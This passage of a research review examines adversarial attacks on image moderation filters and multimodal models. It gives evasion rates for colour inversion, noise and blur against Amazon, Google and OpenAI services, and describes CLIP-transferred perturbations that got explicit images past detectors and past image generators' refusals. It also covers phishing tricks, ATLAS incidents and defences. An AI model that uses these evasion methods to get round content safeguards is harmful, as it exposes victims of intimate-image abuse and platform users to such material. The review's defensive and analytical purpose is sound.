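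| NudeNet (older, trained from scratch) | 100% | 10.5% | 0% | 9.2% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA after further training | 98.6% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 93.6% |

The paper summarises each system by averaging the four columns, which overstates resistance because an attacker would pick whichever method worked best. NudeNet's average is 29.9%, but 25 points of that come from random noise, which didn't affect it. Against the most effective method, the older classifiers have almost no resistance, while InstructBLIP keeps 16.3% of its correct answers and LLaVA keeps 45.8%.

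The large models may seem more robust partly because attacks on them are harder to carry out. An attack on an older classifier has to lower a single score, while an attack on LLaVA has to steer a written answer, and the researchers stopped each attempt after 100 steps. The test also counted errors in both directions, so the figures combine unsafe images that got through with safe images that were flagged after being altered. GPT-4V is missing from the table because outsiders can't compute its gradient.

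Further training is the best-measured defence in this group of studies. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA on their own labelled pictures, with no adversarial examples, and then computed fresh attacks against the new version. It still classified at least 92.6% of the altered pictures correctly. The training also improved its accuracy. Its F1 on held-out pictures from the same collection was 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five outside collections its F1 averaged 0.836, about level with GPT-4V's 0.830, but on one of them it was only 0.557.

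The main practical demands are labelling thousands of pictures by hand and running a large model. The bigger limitation is that the test allowed only very faint changes. As Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018, someone evading a filter can usually make visible changes.

### Seven simple changes

In *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested visible changes to images on three commercial services: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud's SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation. They used two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, greyscale, swapped colour channels and colour inversion, which turns a picture into its negative. None of these changes requires knowledge of the service. The study took about 600,000 queries.

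To compare the three services, the researchers submitted the same 1,000 pornographic pictures to each. The table gives the evasion rates for the changes whose strength cannot be adjusted.

| Service | Flagged before alteration, out of 1,000 | Colour inversion | Greyscale | Swapped colour channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 43.97% | 1.77% | 3.12% |
| Google | 985 | 6.29% | 1.12% | 0.81% |
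| OpenAI | 912 | 8.11% | 4.17% | 1.32% |

Amazon's results suggest that its detector relies more on the pattern of light and dark than on colour. Converting pictures to greyscale, which removes the colour but keeps that pattern, hardly affected the service. Turning them into negatives, which reverses light and dark as well as colour, got 423 of the 962 flagged pictures through.

The other changes can be strengthened until they ruin the picture, so Alecci and colleagues limited them using a standard measure of structural similarity, on which 1 means identical. When they added the strongest black and white specks that kept a picture at 0.6 or above, 45.53% of flagged pictures got past Amazon, 31.68% past Google and 30.37% past OpenAI. With no limit on strength, at least one noisy version of nearly every picture got past OpenAI's service. In 2019, Li and colleagues had reported much the same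 for an earlier generation of services.

The similarity score comes from a formula, and the researchers didn't ask people whether they would still want to look at the altered pictures. A negative of a pornographic picture is easy to recognise but probably much less appealing than the original. That loss of appeal would matter less to someone posting an intimate picture to humiliate the person in it.

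Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing older classifiers with services built on large models doesn't by itself make moderation secure. Their results support this conclusion but can't show whether large models are more or less robust than the older classifiers. OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o, a large model, while Amazon and Google don't disclose enough to tell what theirs use. Google's service withstood inversion slightly better than OpenAI's.

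### Each service as its own yardstick

Alecci and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a service had flagged the original picture and then passed the altered one. They ignored the labels that came with the picture collections, because some labels are wrong and each company has its own rules. If they had used the labels, an attack could have got credit for a swimsuit photograph that a collection labelled unsafe but Google's rules already allowed.

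This isolates the effect of the alteration but leaves out the pictures that a service missed from the start, which a platform choosing a service would also want to know. OpenAI's service passed 88 of the 1,000 pornographic pictures unaltered and another 74 after inversion, so ordinary misses were the larger problem. Amazon's service passed 38 unaltered and another 423 after inversion.

The method also doesn't show whether the original flag was correct. If a service wrongly flags a harmless picture and then correctly passes its negative, the study still counts a successful attack. This hardly matters for the pornographic pictures, but it could for the researchers' other two collections, which they tested only on OpenAI's service. From UnsafeBench they took 3,010 pictures in the sexual, violent and self-harm categories, many of them harmless, and the service flagged 704. Inversion changed the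 decision for 34.66% of those, compared with 8.11% of the pornographic ones. Some of the difference may come from borderline pictures, whose scores need to change only slightly to cross the threshold. Within this collection, pictures of self-harm got through most often and violent ones least often.

The third collection consisted of memes, many of them hateful only because of how the words and the picture combine. The service flagged 1,337 of the 11,605 memes, and inversion got 21.47% of those flagged through. According to OpenAI's documentation, however, the hate category covers only text, and the researchers submitted the memes as pictures. The service had presumably flagged them for something else, such as violence or sexual content, so the result is weak evidence of how well it recognizes hateful memes.

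The study did not measure false alarms on harmless pictures, so a useless service that flagged everything would have had an evasion rate of zero. For two of the services, the researchers had to choose what counted as a flag. For Amazon they counted any moderation label, which is a strict standard. A platform that acted only on Amazon's more confident labels would probably let more altered pictures through.

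Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several checks, testing them regularly on altered pictures and sending doubtful cases for further review, but they didn't measure how well any defence works. Inversion should be among the easier changes to counter, because it is exactly reversible. A platform could submit each picture along with its negative and act on the more serious verdict, though that would double the number of queries and add false alarms from the second check. Noise and blur are harder to counter because they destroy information that no filter can fully restore.

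### Perturbations that transfer from public models

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, returned to faint, computed changes. They altered pictures so that several public CLIP models embedded them close to something else, then submitted them to commercial systems whose inner workings they couldn't see. They used methods known for years, reasoning that if these worked, a more inventive attacker would do better.

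The May 2026 abstract gives success rates of 22% to 100% across six models, but that range combines tests of quite different things. The paper also includes a separate test on news photographs.

| What counted as success | Altered pictures | Systems | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the wrong celebrity whom the researchers had chosen | 90 | 4 | 22–54% |
| Failing to name the right celebrity | 90 | 4 | 84–96% |
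| Calling a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8, tried five times each | 6 | 37.5–100% |
| Agreeing to redraw an explicit picture | 100, made from 10 originals | 3 | 70–100% |

The first two rows show again that causing any error is much easier than causing a particular one. When the researchers halved the permitted change, the systems almost never named the chosen celebrity.

The explicit pictures are the most relevant to moderation. Two commercial detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had flagged all ten originals as pornographic, with average confidence of 99.5% and 98.4%. Zhang and colleagues made ten altered versions of each, designed to make AI models read them as pictures of harmless objects. Both detectors labelled all 100 altered pictures neutral, with average confidence above 90%. Three image generators, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, had refused to make cartoon versions of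 the originals but produced them in most cases once the pictures were altered, and the cartoons were still explicit.

The effect is very large, but the sample is very small. The 100 pictures came from only ten originals, and success with all ten would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 70% for similar pictures. The two detectors are web products that anyone can use, and the study did not test uploading such pictures to a large social network.

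Transfer worked much better here than in several earlier studies. When Han and colleagues altered a document's watermark to mislead one family of models, the change barely affected another family. They had computed their changes on one model's encoder at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues used several encoders at once, which favours changes that mislead all of them. Zhang and colleagues also think that their perturbations carry traces of the target, which any similarly trained encoder might pick up. Four of the five older classifiers in UnsafeBench are built on CLIP, so a filter may unintentionally share a component with the attacker's models. The companies behind the commercial systems do not say whether their filters do.

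The image generators' behaviour suggests that the part of the system that accepts or rejects a picture relies on the embedding, while the part that redraws it follows the visible content. Other methods exploit a similar gap. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that some image files show different content to software than to people.

### When invisible changes matter

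Zhang and colleagues accept that attackers have usually had simpler options than an invisible perturbation, but argue that this changes when people treat a model's answer as authoritative. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine can see the photograph, and might distrust it if it were covered in specks. If it looks normal and the chatbot calls it fake, they have no obvious reason to doubt the answer. Training the model to be more truthful or more cautious wouldn't help, because its answer already accurately reflects its encoder's output.

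In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects and asked the six models whether the drug was safe to take during pregnancy. Five answered yes on all five attempts, and only Gemini recognised the drug. The example used a single picture, which the researchers had to alter more strongly than usual because the models could read the packaging.

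The argument is strong for fact-checking and product advice, where the user has to trust both the picture and the model's verdict on it. It applies less well to ordinary moderation, because an uploader can usually evade the filter with visible changes, as the advertisers on Chinese social networks did. Gilmer and colleagues' objection therefore still holds for most filter evasion, though it predates the use of chatbots to judge pictures.

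Zhang and colleagues say that attentive viewers could notice some of the changes in high-resolution pictures, so "invisible" is also a little strong. When they showed three models an original beside its altered version, the models identified the two as different people, but correctly picked the altered picture when asked which one had been tampered with. A platform might be able to use this by asking about tampering separately, but the researchers report it only as an observation and give no false-alarm rate.

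### Defences against transferred perturbations

Zhang and colleagues are pessimistic about making the models themselves robust. They cite a review of 13 defences published between 2018 and 2020, all of which failed against attacks designed to defeat them. Training on adversarial examples holds up better, but it takes a great deal of computing power for large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. Methods with a mathematical guarantee usually cover only very small changes, and attackers can make larger ones that people still don't notice.

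Even a good defence can lose to repeated attempts. If it stops 95% of altered pictures and an attacker prepares 20 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This assumes that the versions succeed or fail independently, which overstates the attacker's chances if a defence that stops one version also stops similar ones, as it may well do. But the attacker can test the versions without posting them publicly, through an open interface to the same model or on a locked account, and then post only the one that works. Platforms can make this harder by using a model that outsiders can't query and by watching for accounts that upload many versions of one picture.

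The models read prominent text reliably, which gives some protection. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article and left the words alone, the attack failed on every model. An advertiser who needs customers to read a web address therefore also makes it readable to the filter. Longer answers can also help reveal an attack. A chatbot that explained its advice about a pair of worn-out shoes mentioned the expensive brand that the altered picture imitated, which could have alerted the buyer. Zhang and colleagues suggest making models describe what they see, but they don't measure how many attacks this would expose, and a platform checking millions of pictures would have to pay for the extra text.

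Hash matching should also survive this kind of attack fairly well. A faint change computed to mislead CLIP would probably leave most of a picture's perceptual hash unchanged, so a known abuse image would still match its entry in the database.

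## The search for confirmed criminal use, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 researchers had published thousands of papers on attacking machine-learning systems, but much less was known about what criminals did. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) and found that only 20% experimented on a real system. They then looked for evidence of real attacks, and their team included staff from Meta and from Norton's research group who could describe systems that outsiders seldom see.

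### Four layers at Facebook

One of their case studies follows a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook. Facebook's content classifier is only the last of four layers, whereas academic papers usually imagine a single classifier that immediately blocks or allows the picture.

The automation layer checks whether a program is making the post and stops anyone who sends many queries in a short time. The access layer checks whether the account gained permission to post legitimately, since most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The activity layer monitors behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users. Only the application layer classifies the content itself, using the nudity and hate-speech classifiers that researchers usually attack.

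A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer blocked them. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower limit on how fast it can post. A separate component then chooses whether to ban the account, remove the content, show a CAPTCHA or wait. The same picture can get different responses at different times, so trial and error is much less informative than it was in Li and colleagues' tests of commercial services.

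These layers give far less protection against someone who posts one intimate picture to humiliate a former partner. That person posts by hand from a real account with a normal history, so only the checks on the picture itself can stop the post. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the last layer to be small in scale and come from real users. They describe how the defence works but don't say how often any layer fails, so readers can't judge its effectiveness from the case study.

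### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The researchers looked for real attacks among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A cybersecurity company let them examine the logs of its commercial detector, which uses several image classifiers to look for copied logos, login forms and other signs of phishing. The detector gives each page a score, and a human analyst reviews the pages with inconclusive scores.

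In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most frequently imitated websites. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The other inspected pages were hard to classify for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. Attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. They also stretched logos, put patterns behind them, misspelt words such as "password" or left out the company's name, and some pages combined several tricks. The most common tricks stop OCR from reading the name correctly, which phishers have been doing for decades.

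Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these methods were effective, took little effort, and were unlikely to have come from gradient computations. They said they could be certain only by asking the attacker, because a computed change is extremely difficult to distinguish from an educated guess.

If the researchers would have recognised a computed perturbation, finding none in 100 pages suggests that fewer than about 3% of similar pages contain one, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But the detector had been uncertain about every page in the sample. A fully successful adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would see it. The sample is therefore good evidence only about attacks that partly worked.

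The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search like this misses any report that describes an attack in everyday language.

### Eight "real-world" cases

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined claims that adversarial attacks had already happened outside the laboratory. They took most of their cases from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. They counted a case as real-world only if the attacker intended harm and the target was an organisation outside academia that did not want the attack. The final version of the paper, from 2025, discusses eight cases.

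| Case | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| A printed pattern on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition | Academic researchers |
| Copying a machine-translation service by querying it | Academic researchers |
| A sound that makes a voice check accept the wrong speaker | Academic researchers |
| Malware disguised to get past the antivirus program Cylance | People who reported the weakness |
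| Spam disguised to get past Proofpoint's email filter | People who reported the weakness |
| A face-recognition company's exposed data, which could have helped an attacker | People who reported the weakness |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | A rival company, which denied it |
| Fake faces that passed an identity check at a Chinese tax office | Criminals |

Only the tax fraud is clearly a crime. Raff and colleagues also give reasons why many of the other attacks would not appeal much to criminals. In some cases the attacker had an easier way to achieve the same goal, and in others the attack would have defeated its own purpose. For example, someone who wears a hat with a strange sticker to avoid recognition may attract more attention from people nearby.

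The tax fraudsters obtained $77 million by stealing photographs of real people and using deepfake software to make the faces move as if a live person were responding. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) adds that they used a modified phone, which fed the pictures straight to the software instead of using the camera.

Neither account suggests that the fraudsters computed a perturbation. The face in each picture belonged to the person whose identity they had stolen, and the software wrongly accepted it as a live person. But someone who wanted to deposit an altered image of a cheque without photographing it would also have to bypass the phone's camera, and criminals have evidently managed that when the reward was large enough.

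One crime in eight cases doesn't show how often criminals attack AI systems. Raff and colleagues left out ATLAS cases that relied on human effort alone, and people disguise many banned pictures by hand. The eight cases also don't include the thousands of disguised adverts on Chinese social networks that Yuan and colleagues reported in 2019.

### Attackers with unlimited attempts

Eykholt and colleagues discussed four ATLAS cases and found that criminals had committed only one, the tax fraud already counted.

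Eykholt and colleagues mainly complain that researchers judge attacks more leniently than defences. A new defence has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works and can query it without limit, while researchers proposing an attack can assume that the attacker has this access. One published attack on hospital software that looks for staff snooping in patients' records assumes that a doctor or nurse knows how the software works and much of what is in the access log. The log averaged 82,498 entries a week, and Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working every day would see about 140 of them. The laboratory attack on cheque software made similarly generous assumptions about the attacker.

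In all four ATLAS cases, the attacker could try as often as they liked. Eykholt and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect these repeated attempts. They made 100 black-box attacks on a small image classifier, and all succeeded, after an average of about 63 queries. They then added a monitor that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm if a new query nearly matched one of them. Only 24 of the 100 attacks succeeded before the alarm. An attacker could avoid detection by sending unrelated pictures between the real queries, but this took many more queries and a correct guess about the monitor's memory.

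If companies monitored their systems this way and published the results, several years without a report would be fairly good evidence that few people were trying these attacks. But some attackers would never trigger the monitor, because they can refine an image elsewhere and may send the target only the finished version. Zhang and colleagues prepared their pictures on public models before submitting them to commercial systems, and a cheque fraudster could experiment on a private copy of the software.

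### The ATLAS list in 2026

MITRE has expanded ATLAS since these studies. In 2024 it launched a website where organisations can report AI incidents, according to MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024). ATLAS contained 33 case studies in September 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025), and 57 in August 2026, according to the training company EC-Council (2026).

MITRE also began to label each technique by the strength of the evidence that it works. The lowest label, "feasible", means researchers have shown that the technique works, and the highest is "realized". Cunningham (2026) describes a new filter based on these labels. The labels describe techniques in general, so a "realized" technique may never have been used on a moderation filter or a cheque reader.

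The July 2026 release of the catalogue is more useful because MITRE ATLAS (2026) marks each case as an incident or an exercise. In a copy dated 5 August 2026, the cases numbered 25 to 36 are four incidents and eight exercises, none of which involves content moderation or cheques. These twelve cases make up only about a fifth of the catalogue, so the rest could still include a relevant incident.

Two of the four incidents concern stolen access to language models and models that contained malware. The third is about ProKYC, a tool that criminals can buy to create fake identity documents and videos for opening accounts with financial companies. It is the closest of the twelve to bank fraud, but the tool fakes a person's identity instead of changing how software reads a sum of money.

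The fourth incident is the phishing study. MITRE ATLAS calls the altered pages "adversarial examples" and reports that changing the logos got the pages past the classifier that compares a page's appearance with that of the real page. Other parts of the detector still flagged them. A reader who only counted the incidents might take this one for a computed attack, but Apruzzese and colleagues thought that unlikely.

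Cases can also be slow to reach the catalogue. The phishing pages date from July 2022 and the paper about them from December of that year, but MITRE created the entry in September 2025. ProKYC became public in October 2024 and entered the catalogue 13 months later. An attack from the past year could be missing because nobody has added it yet. The keyword search of the AI Incident Database is more than four years old, so it is even less help with recent attacks.

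### How much silence proves

These audits, searches and twelve ATLAS entries identify no criminal who used a computed perturbation against a moderation filter, or an adversarial example of any kind against a cheque reader. How strongly this suggests that no such attacks occurred depends on how likely they were to become public.

Suppose that *n* attacks have taken place and that each had a probability *r* of being recorded, independently of the others. The chance that none of them was recorded is

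(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Number of attacks | No record if *r* = 0.1% | No record if *r* = 1% | No record if *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |

If there had been 100 attacks, an empty record would be unsurprising if each had a 1% chance of being recorded, but very surprising if each had a 5% chance. Someone who initially thought no attacks and 100 attacks were equally likely should therefore raise the probability of no attacks from 50% to 73% if the chance is 1%, and to 99.4% if it is 5%. An empty record is always some evidence that attacks are rare, but we can't say how much without knowing *r*, the chance that an attack is recorded.

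For moderation filters, *r* is probably low. A successful evasion produces no alert, so someone has to come across the picture, realise that the uploader altered it to fool the software, and tell the public. To use invented figures, if the chances of these three steps were 20%, 25% and 20%, the chance of all three would be 1%. Platforms may also prefer not to publish a trick that others could copy.

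With cheques, the first step is more likely because the payer has a reason to complain, but the second is less likely. If the bank treats the wrong sum as an ordinary reading error, the attack won't appear in a list of AI incidents.

The formula also assumes that each attack is discovered or missed independently of the others. Real attacks often belong to campaigns, like the 1,325 adverts that one group posted on Baidu Tieba. Suppose ten groups made ten attacks each, and investigators had a 5% chance of discovering all of a group's attacks and otherwise discovered none. The chance of having no record of any attack would be 60%, compared with 0.6% for 100 independent attacks that each had a 5% chance of discovery.

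### Why companies may not look

Many companies don't treat adversarial attacks as a priority. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies, and only six were ready to assign staff to make their models more robust. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already got past detection.

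Raff and colleagues give a simple calculation that supports this attitude. Suppose a model classifies a share *A* of ordinary inputs correctly, and a share *p* of all inputs are attacks that always fool it. A hardened version handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, but its accuracy is lower by *z*. If every mistake costs the same, and the hardening itself is free, the hardened version is better only when

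*z* < *A* × *p*.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the limit on lost accuracy is 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened version must be more than 94.05% accurate. If only one input in a thousand is an attack, the limit falls to less than a tenth of a point.

The result changes if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. At 100 times the damage, the company could accept a loss of about 8.6 points even with one attack per thousand inputs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves the money abroad. They say adversarial attacks are a special risk for banks and governments.

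A company still needs a value for *p*. If it relies on public lists of incidents, it will probably choose a number close to zero. It will then have little reason to look for attacks, and the lists will stay short whether or not attacks are happening.

Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly check a random sample of their models' decisions by hand. This gives much better evidence than waiting for reports. If a platform examined 3,000 random uploads that its filter had passed and found no attacks, it could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of all the uploads the filter passed. The reviewers would have to recognise an attack, which is fairly easy with a blurred pornographic picture. On a cheque, they could compare the recorded amount with the handwriting, but they might not know whether a mismatch was deliberate.

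### Why criminals may not bother

The best argument that computed attacks are rare is that criminals have easier methods that work. This argument doesn't depend on the public record. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that there are "very few cases" of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. They give the usual explanation, that using gradients is rarely the easiest way for attackers to get what they want.

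The disguised adverts on Chinese social networks and the figures on cheque fraud both support this explanation. Because Yuan and colleagues searched for nearly invisible perturbations, their failure to find any is stronger evidence than an empty incident list.

A 2021 contest analysed by Apruzzese and colleagues gives some idea of how much work it takes to evade detection. Contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two specialists who relied on detailed knowledge of web pages, used only 320 queries. They finished on the last day because they had waited to see how their rivals did. A single person in third place used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The fourth team used 9,982, probably with an automated method that took little human effort. The number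 of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. A criminal with free access to a system might prefer running thousands of automated queries to spending a few days of an expert's time.

In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models. The record is very incomplete, but it is enough to rule this out, because attacks on that scale would have been hard to miss.

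Later papers often repeat the conclusion that real attackers don't use gradients, but they don't always add evidence for it. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) say there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. Their source is the 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, so they are repeating its finding, not reporting a new search.

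The argument from cost also has exceptions. The group behind ProKYC did the difficult technical work and sold the result to people who couldn't do it themselves. A similar tool for altering pictures or cheques would greatly reduce the skill each buyer needed.

Nasr and colleagues found another exception in Gmail's defences against malware. With Google's permission, they tested a component that identifies each file's type and sends the file to a suitable scanner. Google had published the model Gmail used, so the researchers could attack it as a white box. Small computed changes misled it in 90% of cases, and they showed that a file altered this way could get through the whole system. They argue that this was easier than the usual ways of disguising malware. Google has since introduced a defence that makes the attack much harder.

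The computed attack was the easier option here because the private system relied on a public model for an important task. Attackers may have a similar shortcut against moderation filters built on CLIP, but the cheque software in the laboratory attack was not public.
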